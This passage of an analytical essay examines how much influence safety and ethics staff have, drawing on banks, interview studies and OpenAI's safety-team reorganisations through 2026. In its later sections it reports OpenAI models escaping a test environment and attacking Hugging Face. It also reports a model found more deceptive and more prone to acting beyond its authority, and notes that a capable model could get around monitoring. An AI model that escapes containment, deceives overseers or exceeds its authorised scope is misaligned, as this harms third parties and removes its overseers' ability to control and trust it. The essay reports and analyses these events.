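The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Those that counted appointments found no benefit or some harm, while those that measured pay, reporting lines or overall strength found some benefit. The mere presence of a risk officer can't explain much of Ellul and Yerramilli's result, because nearly every bank in their sample had one by the time of the crisis. But the evidence that appointments alone do little is stronger than the evidence that status does a lot. The index and the reporting-line data don't cover whether risk officers could veto trades or went on to run their banks, the two things that matter most for the comparison with AI companies.

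### Silicon Valley Bank's vacancy

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022. It had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023 when customers rushed to withdraw their money. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers as well as its own supervisors.

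The bank had bought most of the bonds before the post fell empty, so the vacancy cannot explain why it bought them. The vacancy may have mattered more during 2022, when rates were rising and a senior risk officer could have pressed the bank to sell some bonds or hedge against further losses. But the bank left the post open for months that year, so it might not have listened to a risk officer if it had hired one.

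## Careers of ethics and safety staff in technology companies

AI companies do not publish data on their safety staff comparable to the pay figures of listed banks or the promotion rates of Air Force pilots. Most of what outsiders know about these careers comes from interviews. The first interviews were with ethics staff at large software companies, who worked on problems such as racial bias in face recognition. These companies judged them under promotion rules designed for people who build products.

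### Levels, reviews and launches

Large technology companies rank their engineers by numbered levels, which determine their pay and the difficulty of the problems they are expected to handle. Google, for instance, starts new graduates at level 3. At higher levels, engineers can usually advance either by managing people or by doing harder technical work. This should suit safety researchers, who can become senior without running a product. But a high technical level, though it brings money and respect, doesn't give them authority over launches, which usually belongs to a product executive.

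In performance reviews once or twice a year, employees describe what they achieved, colleagues comment, and managers compare ratings across teams. For many years, a Google engineer who wanted promotion sent this evidence to a committee of more senior engineers from other teams. Such a committee can protect a safety engineer from a manager who resented the engineer's objection to a project. But its members have to judge unfamiliar work from documents, which favours achievements that are easy to count.

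Promotion rules probably steer safety staff towards building tools and writing research papers, and away from arguing against releases. Suppose one engineer launches a feature that 20 million people use, while another finds a flaw that leads the company to drop a different feature. The first can show the promotion committee the user numbers, but the second has to convince it that the dropped feature would have caused harm, and the team whose product she stopped may write some of the comments on her work. She would have a better chance of promotion if she built a filter that cut successful attacks from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, because the filter would count as a launch.

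Technology companies also pay partly in shares, which employees typically receive in stages over about four years. Shares give employees a reason to prevent a scandal that could ruin the company. But a safety engineer who delays a product also loses money, along with her colleagues, if a rival takes the company's customers in the meantime.

OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", whatever their seniority. A product manager therefore cannot dismiss an objection because of the objector's junior title, and a researcher can move into safety work without appearing to be demoted. Pay and access to executives still differ, however, so influence depends more on reputation and personal ties, which a reorganisation can break. The shared title also makes it harder for outsiders to count safety staff in senior posts, the way Pfeffer and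 Salancik counted committee seats in Illinois.

### Interviews with ethics staff, 2019 to 2023

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. They called the interviewees "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, the owner of a project is the person responsible for it. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, people discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual personnel reviews. One interviewee said that employers rewarded staff for revenue, launches and clicks.

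Ethics owners also had few successes to point to, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. A follow-up report, *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), listed "nonmeasurable impact" among six tensions in the job.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness and accountability. Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations, and some risked their advancement by investigating models about to go into use. In several cases, the company created a full-time team because of their findings.

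Rank affected who was heard. Several senior people told Rakova and colleagues that managers listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered had seen ethical problems but said that more senior people made the decisions. At a workshop the researchers ran, several groups proposed that employees, oversight committees and board members should all be able to veto AI systems, and that no other consideration could override the veto.

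For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and obtained 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who had worked on AI ethics. Many of the others they contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The researchers called ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because these workers had little authority and had to win over colleagues one at a time.

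Launch dates, metrics and frequent reorganisations all made ethics work harder. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team in holding up a product. An intern had to find evidence that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by acting on it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern's team had three bosses in three months.

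Product staff risked their promotions if they missed a deadline because they were investigating an ethical concern. Ethics staff had to tell product staff to stop, often without the rank to make the decision themselves. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced greater risks, partly because their experience made them more likely to speak up.

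Some ethics staff succeeded, especially when they joined a project early or presented an ethical problem as a fault in the product. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make something better. Chief risk officers in banks gained standing in much the same way, by serving their employers' existing goals. Presenting ethical problems as product faults works when a fix improves the product, but it offers little help to someone who thinks the company should not launch the product.

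These samples are all small, and the researchers found many interviewees through introductions. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, though fear may have kept the most exposed people away. Nobody compared the promotion rates of ethics staff with those of other employees, as GAO did for drone pilots. The interviews therefore show how ethics work could damage a career, but not how often it did.

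### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group inside the company's AI division. In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Gebru and Mitchell therefore had the outside reputation that one might expect to protect an internal critic.

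In 2020, the Google researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudice they absorb from internet text. Google was developing these models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and already used them in its search engine. That November, a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

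Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if the company refused, she would agree a date to leave. She also criticised Google's treatment of minority staff in an email to an internal group for women. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had fired her.

Google said Gebru had resigned, which she denied. Jeff Dean, who led the AI division, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's managers made her departure immediate, saying that parts of her email to the women's group were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice and applied the two-week rule inconsistently.

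Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked Mitchell out of her account, and on 19 February it dismissed her. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to news reports, she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

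Google's managers held the authority, according to both sides' accounts. Gebru and Mitchell ran a team, but they could not block a model and needed permission to publish their own research. An outsider cannot determine whether Google enforced its review rules fairly or whether Mitchell's conduct justified dismissal.

More than a thousand Google employees and many academics signed a protest letter in their support. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company. Google revised its procedures for reviewing papers and handling sensitive departures, and put its responsible-AI teams under a vice-president, Marian Croak. These changes affected how Google managed researchers, but there is no public sign that it delayed or altered a language model because of the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

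Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed in the years after Gebru's departure cited it as evidence of the risk they were taking. A prominent dismissal probably deters people from a specialty faster than the poor promotion prospects that Rosen described.

### Safety staff in 2025 and 2026

Safety researchers at today's AI companies may have higher status than the ethics staff of 2019. Many have the same technical training as the people who build the models, and their employers talk openly about catastrophic risk. One employee of a leading company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), was impressed that its leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. But people at such companies also described massive commercial incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that safety teams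 face pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date, much like the pressure ethics staff described.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated how many people do safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent, and cites reports of about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The total is only a rough guide, because alignment research, testing, moderation and policy are different jobs and Mentat found no definition of which ones counted.

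Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's open posts in March 2026, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent of OpenAI's, up from 18 per cent. Research of every kind, including safety research, made up 12 per cent of open posts at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to a company's current staff, but if the companies fill these posts, safety staff will have more and more colleagues whose success depends on having something new to sell.

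Public pay figures do not separate safety researchers from the people who make models more capable, and AI companies do not publish how many employees move between the two kinds of work. Such moves do happen. For example, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024 to focus on alignment and left the following year for the start-up Thinking Machines, where he is chief scientist.

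### Leaving for a rival

A leading AI researcher can join a competitor within weeks, often for more money, whereas a US naval aviator frustrated with the battleship admirals in 1930 could not transfer his rank to a rival navy. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. It argues that losing staff could be fatal to an AI company, which gives employees unusual power over their executives.

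Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to the rapid progress of its technology, and people close to the AI companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash. Researchers may well have changed these decisions, but the decisions concerned politics rather than the release of a model.

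This bargaining power belongs mainly to people who are hard to replace, as Hickson and colleagues' theory of departmental power would predict. A safety researcher who could also train a leading model has more of it than a specialist in testing. Even the scarcest staff have limited power. According to the Brookings essay, perhaps no employee can stop a release single-handedly, because executives control the budgets and can usually find a replacement. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

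Leaving can also be expensive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly criticised its safety practices, gave up his shares to do so, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, so his departure gave some support to the argument inside the company.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when an organisation declines, the people who care most about quality may leave first, depriving those who stay of the strongest voices for improvement. Safety teams seem vulnerable to this. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026, and *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety left that summer. The frustrated naval aviators of the 1920s had nowhere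 comparable to go, so many were still in the Navy when it needed aviator admirals twenty years later.

Departures can also spread safety expertise. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a different approach to safety, and a company with a good reputation can attract researchers who are disappointed with its rivals. A safety researcher's career may therefore span several companies, and counting promotions at only one of them would miss this. However, a researcher who reaches a senior post elsewhere no longer has a say in the first company's releases.

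Employees can also act together without leaving. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Military officers could hardly organise a public petition like this against their service's plans.

### Whether safety jobs are ceremonial

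People who want to reduce the dangers of AI disagree about whether to take safety jobs at the companies that build it. Critics argue that many of these jobs are nearly ceremonial. They say a small team cannot keep up with a company that releases larger models every few months, and that the team's research helps the company reassure regulators and recruit idealistic engineers. Some would prefer that companies not hire for these roles at all, so that the public could see how little restraint there is.

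Ali and colleagues draw on sociologists who found that organisations often respond to outside pressure by creating formal policies that have little effect on daily work, a gap known as decoupling. They also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. This figure is hard to interpret because the same auditors may have had other recommendations accepted.

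Defenders of safety jobs reply that only insiders can study the newest models before release with enough compute to do the work. Insiders can also warn the public if the company behaves recklessly. An engineer who eats lunch every day with someone worried about the technology may take the danger more seriously. And if the company's leaders change their minds after an accident, experienced safety staff will already be in place.

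The critics have a good answer to the last point, which is that competition may push a company's leaders the other way. Remmelt Ellen, one of the critics, has pressed defenders to say when insiders would resist if they have not done so yet. But the interviews do not support the view that the jobs are purely for show. Ethics staff sometimes changed products, though their success depended heavily on whether a particular team was willing to listen. The same job can therefore have real influence on one project and none on the next, which is roughly what one would expect when staff have access but no power to block decisions.

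### Whether promotion changes people

A safety researcher who became the executive who approves releases would have revenue targets, shares worth a lot of money and daily contact with colleagues who think a delay would be a mistake. She may come to agree with them. The company would then make the same decisions as before, even with a safety specialist approving releases.

This could happen without anybody changing their mind, because executives may promote the safety researchers who object least. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues about another route, in which responsibility for ethics moved, as companies matured, from engineers and managers who acted on principle to directors, senior executives and lawyers who wanted to protect the company from risk. The new people in charge may have been just as conscientious, but would have had less reason to act on a harm that cost the company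 nothing.

A promoted researcher might also change her mind for good reasons. From a senior post she can see how earlier warnings turned out, and how a delay would harm customers or set back other safety projects. If she objects less often after promotion, her judgement may have improved, or the company's interests may have distorted it. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by comparing what the same people recommended on similar evidence before and after promotion, but they would need internal records that companies seldom release.

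Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so senior people do not necessarily stop expressing worry in public. Signing required fairly little of them, however, because the statement asks for government support and does not commit either company to delay a model.

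## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to August 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that few of its safety leaders kept the same post for two years. By February 2026 it had disbanded three specialised teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded a fourth that July, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders know a good deal about these changes because several people involved explained why they left, and reporters saw internal memos.

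Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and by December the company had given up looking for a successor, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). OpenAI instead divided the work among three groups. Safety Systems handled the safe release of models, Superalignment studied future systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed models for catastrophic risks. Two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, worked on broader questions about the company's purpose and plans.

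| Team | Leaders | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI dissolved it in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Disputed since August 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Under a research executive since July 2026 |

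### Superalignment and the compute promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. The team began with high status because its leaders were Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Leike, a well-known alignment researcher. OpenAI also promised the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then.

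A guaranteed share of compute is the closest thing in an AI company to the separate budget of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. The promised share was less generous than it sounded, because it was 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and did not grow with the company. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and 500,000 two years later, the promised 20,000 would fall from 20 per cent of its total to 4 per cent.

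The team apparently did not get even the compute it was promised, according to reporting by the magazine Fortune cited in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not publish the team's allocation, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was. Pfeffer and Salancik's university study suggested that power shows most clearly in how scarce resources are divided. By that measure, the team had surprisingly little power for one headed by a co-founder.

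One likely reason is that Sutskever had lost his standing. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed himself under heavy pressure. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. According to Obsolete, Sutskever never went back to the office, so the team's most senior sponsor was absent for more than half of the team's existence.

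Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month. Its researchers joined the company's main research division. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities. Unlike Moffett's Bureau, Superalignment had only a promise and two prominent leaders to rely on.

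### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI as a policy researcher, rose to head of policy research and then became senior adviser for AGI readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brundage advised executives and the board on how to prepare for it. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

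According to the farewell message that Obsolete reprinted, the team's economists moved together to join the company's new chief economist Ronnie Chatterji, its other members went to various teams, and Brundage worked with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment.

Brundage wrote publicly that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they did not need safety staff to convince them of the problem, and something else kept them from solving it. Brundage said he left because he wanted to publish more freely than the company allowed and expected to achieve more as an independent researcher. He also wrote that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do. One commentator inferred that they had not listened, but Brundage did not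 say so.

He rose to a senior title and had the board's attention, but he had no power to stop a release.

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day that his chief technical officer, Mira Murati, resigned. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a more technical description from the company, that the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". By early 2026 the team had only seven employees. OpenAI moved them to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". About five months later, he announced that he too would leave. A team of seven with such a broad job probably had little to do with individual releases, so its closure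 is weaker evidence about OpenAI's decisions than the changes at Preparedness are.

### Changes of leader at Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for the abilities that were supposed to delay a release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. The company described this as a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job did not appear nearly as prominent as the old one.

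Both accounts reflect poorly on the status of safety work at OpenAI. If OpenAI's was accurate, moving from safety to research on making models more capable was a step up. The anonymous source's account would mean that OpenAI had demoted an unusually powerful safety executive. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

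Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. By April 2025 he had left the role to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare, because he wanted to write code again after years as a manager. OpenAI told Obsolete that by then it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group.

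Eight months later, OpenAI was again looking for a single leader. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes an advertisement for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy for assessing dangerous capabilities. Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026. If the Financial Times is right that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, he led it for about six months, and none of its three leaders lasted a year, compared with the eight-year term of the director of Naval Reactors.

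The leadership changes may not have affected the testers' work much, but each new leader needed time to win executives' trust. The testers may also have had less time with each model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices remained rigorous. That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

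### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for dangerous models. It replaced the first version, from December 2023, and covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

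Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may develop such a model behind strong security, but it must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The Critical threshold applies to capabilities that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the company writes itself.

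The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned model testing to the Preparedness team. OpenAI said at the time that the team also forecast risks, ran safety drills and sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The group, made up of senior people from across the company, can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections.

Its advice then goes to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, which is Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates. Leadership can accept or reject the advice. OpenAI describes these decisions as final, although the board's safety committee oversees them and the board can reverse them. Safety staff therefore test and advise, but unlike the engineers and auditors in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, none of them can withhold approval.

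The one decision the Safety Advisory Group makes itself is whether to approve threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. These help determine which results count as dangerous. The group's informal influence may be greater. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was in effect running all the governance work, including the judgements about which safeguards a model needed. But the framework did not name the group's members, and outsiders do not know how often Altman has rejected the group's advice.

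A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased with the 2025 revision but pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

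OpenAI can revise its Preparedness Framework at any time because its commitments are voluntary (Fortune, 2026). European law has required leading developers to have a policy of this kind since August 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit European and Californian rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### The reorganisation of July 2026

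Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. Three years later he succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems, so an analyst could evidently rise quickly in the safety organisation. In July 2026, after a reorganisation placed safety and research under one executive, he told colleagues he was leaving.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change to staff in a memo seen by Zeff, who broke the story in Wired. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that week and said that it showed concerning misaligned behaviour compared with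 earlier models.

Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Glaese's appointment is nonetheless the closest OpenAI came in this period to the promotion pathway Rosen describes, because an alignment specialist rose to a post responsible for both research and safety. But she still reports to Chen, and the framework leaves release decisions to Altman or his delegate.

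Other safety leaders left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Agarwal, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had spent less than a year in the job. The company's chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer also left that summer, as OpenAI prepared to go public.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. The timing drew attention because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relays a source's description of "a bubbling sense of anxiety"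 among staff that the company was not focused enough.

OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. They differ over whether those leaders still form a team. The practical question is whether anyone below Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems, works full time on how the risks fit together. Scandinaro's role was supposed to cover that. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness,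 but the spokesperson's statement in August mentioned only Jain and the leaders for each subject.

### Whether safety belongs inside research

OpenAI's argument for merging safety with research is that safety staff who work alongside researchers can change how a model is trained. Researchers choose the training data and decide which behaviour to reward. A safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can add filters or ask for a delay, but many of the model's behaviours are hard to change by then. Chen told Zeff that safety needed an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly defended the August changes as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

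People outside the company made the same case in 2024. The Information's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reported that several AI safety experts thought separating Superalignment from other researchers had been a mistake, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. Moffett's reason for keeping naval aviators out of a separate corps also applies here, since safety researchers who belong to the main research division may have a better chance of running it.

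The newsletter aidatumpoint argues in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the reporting line matters more than the number of departures. A tester who finds a serious problem now reports it through Jain and Glaese to Chen, who is also responsible for getting new models trained. Glaese has the same conflict on a smaller scale. NASA's shuttle safety staff were in a similar position before the loss of Columbia. In 2024 The Information noted that folding safety into research appeared to concentrate more power under Altman.

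Constantin raises the other main objection, that no single team now assesses all the risks together, even though risks can combine. OpenAI warned in the framework that a model with strong hacking skills, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might get around the company's monitoring and so hide every other risk. One specialist might find the hacking skills tolerable, and another the autonomy. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are meant to put such findings together, but it is hard to judge from outside whether they can do so at the pace Chen described.

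Separating alignment research from the final check resolves much of this disagreement. Alignment research changes how a model behaves, so it benefits from being close to the people who train models. Whoever does the final check has to judge whether the training succeeded, and sharing the trainers' deadlines would give them a reason to say yes. The US Navy kept its aviators in the main line of promotion but gave its submarine auditors an independent office. OpenAI could use both arrangements, with Glaese in charge of alignment research and a tester who reports to the board. Its July reorganisation put both kinds of work under the same executive.

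### The pauses of summer 2026

During the same weeks, OpenAI made some of its biggest sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of them. Employees were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended their access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

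OpenAI made a larger decision after the attack on Hugging Face. By late July, outside experts were telling Fortune that OpenAI might already have passed its own Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which would require it to stop development. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening the limits on its test environments and preparing another version of the framework. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that training of the upcoming Astra model had also stopped for two weeks, according to the newsletter thezvi.

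Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. This claim is harder to check than the 2023 promise of 20 per cent, but the pauses make it more believable because the company was giving up training time.

These decisions suggest that safety does not always lose influence when OpenAI breaks up a team, but they do not show that the July reorganisation worked. The company's models had attacked an outside business, and executives would have known something was wrong without a safety department. Hickson and colleagues' theory also predicts that such an accident would temporarily give safety staff more power. To know whether safety staff had any independent effect, one would need to see what they recommended before the attack and whether anyone acted on it.

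### What departures can prove

An analysis in Lawfare argued that for a researcher worried about AI, a job at OpenAI was "hard to beat", because the company had the best models to study and enormous resources. Someone who gave that up in 2024 probably had a serious reason. Leaving is weaker evidence of one now that other companies have models just as good. A safety researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic gives up much less than Leike's colleagues would have by leaving the field.

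Their reasons also varied widely. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety, while Candela wanted to write code. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that Achiam told staff his decision was not tied to any one incident. A source told Axios that people saw the departures of summer 2026 as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The source was describing the whole group of executives and may not have meant safety staff, but some people do leave because their employer wants them to.

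Friendly farewells are hard to interpret for a different reason. Obsolete suggests that a safety researcher who leaves unhappy may hold back because public criticism could discourage other careful people from joining, which would do harm if the company's leaders are open to persuasion. Brundage's warm message is consistent with this idea, but equally with his having few complaints.

Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and gave the details to a journalist. OpenAI then said it would stop. The silence of people who left before that date is therefore weak evidence about their views of the company.

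Staff who remain may be content, or they may be waiting for shares, bound by confidentiality or fond of their colleagues. Brundage told his colleagues that people almost always overestimate how bad the consequences of raising concerns will be. He had often raised concerns himself, but he was also senior and well connected, and a junior tester might face worse consequences.

The available figures don't show whether safety staff left OpenAI at an unusual rate, because they don't include the rate for other researchers over the same months. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of AGI had left by that August. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. But turnover is high throughout the company. When Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, only five of the 29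 authors then at OpenAI were still there, and not all of the 29 worked on safety.

Documents from the time are better evidence than farewell messages because they were written without hindsight. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 drew on secret memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead. The magazine argued that Altman had repeatedly set aside safety commitments he supported in public. However, both men were in conflict with Altman, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

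A team's closure is also ambiguous, since its work can continue under another name. Brundage's economists kept working together under Chatterji, and the people who tested for biological risks in June 2026 were probably still doing so in September. OpenAI can therefore fairly complain about headlines that treat every reorganisation as a retreat. But a team can also keep its name after losing its compute, as Superalignment apparently did for much of its existence.

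Reorganisations do more certain damage to careers. A researcher who joined Superalignment in 2023 hoping to succeed Leike would have seen his post disappear within a year. If they had then moved to Preparedness, they would have had three leaders by February 2026 and a long gap with none. OpenAI's younger staff have therefore had little reason to expect that safety work leads to senior posts. Glaese's is the only new senior post they could work towards, and they will have more reason to expect promotion if another safety specialist succeeds her.

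## OpenAI's cancelled model release

On 28 September 2026, two months after putting its safety teams under a research executive, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Its tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more often acted beyond what it was authorised to do. This is stronger evidence of researchers' influence than any of the company's earlier safety disputes, because researchers objected to a particular product and the company cancelled its launch, though it is less certain that their objections were the reason.

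### What the tests found

In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope of its authority, and the other whether it reported what it had done. OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers.

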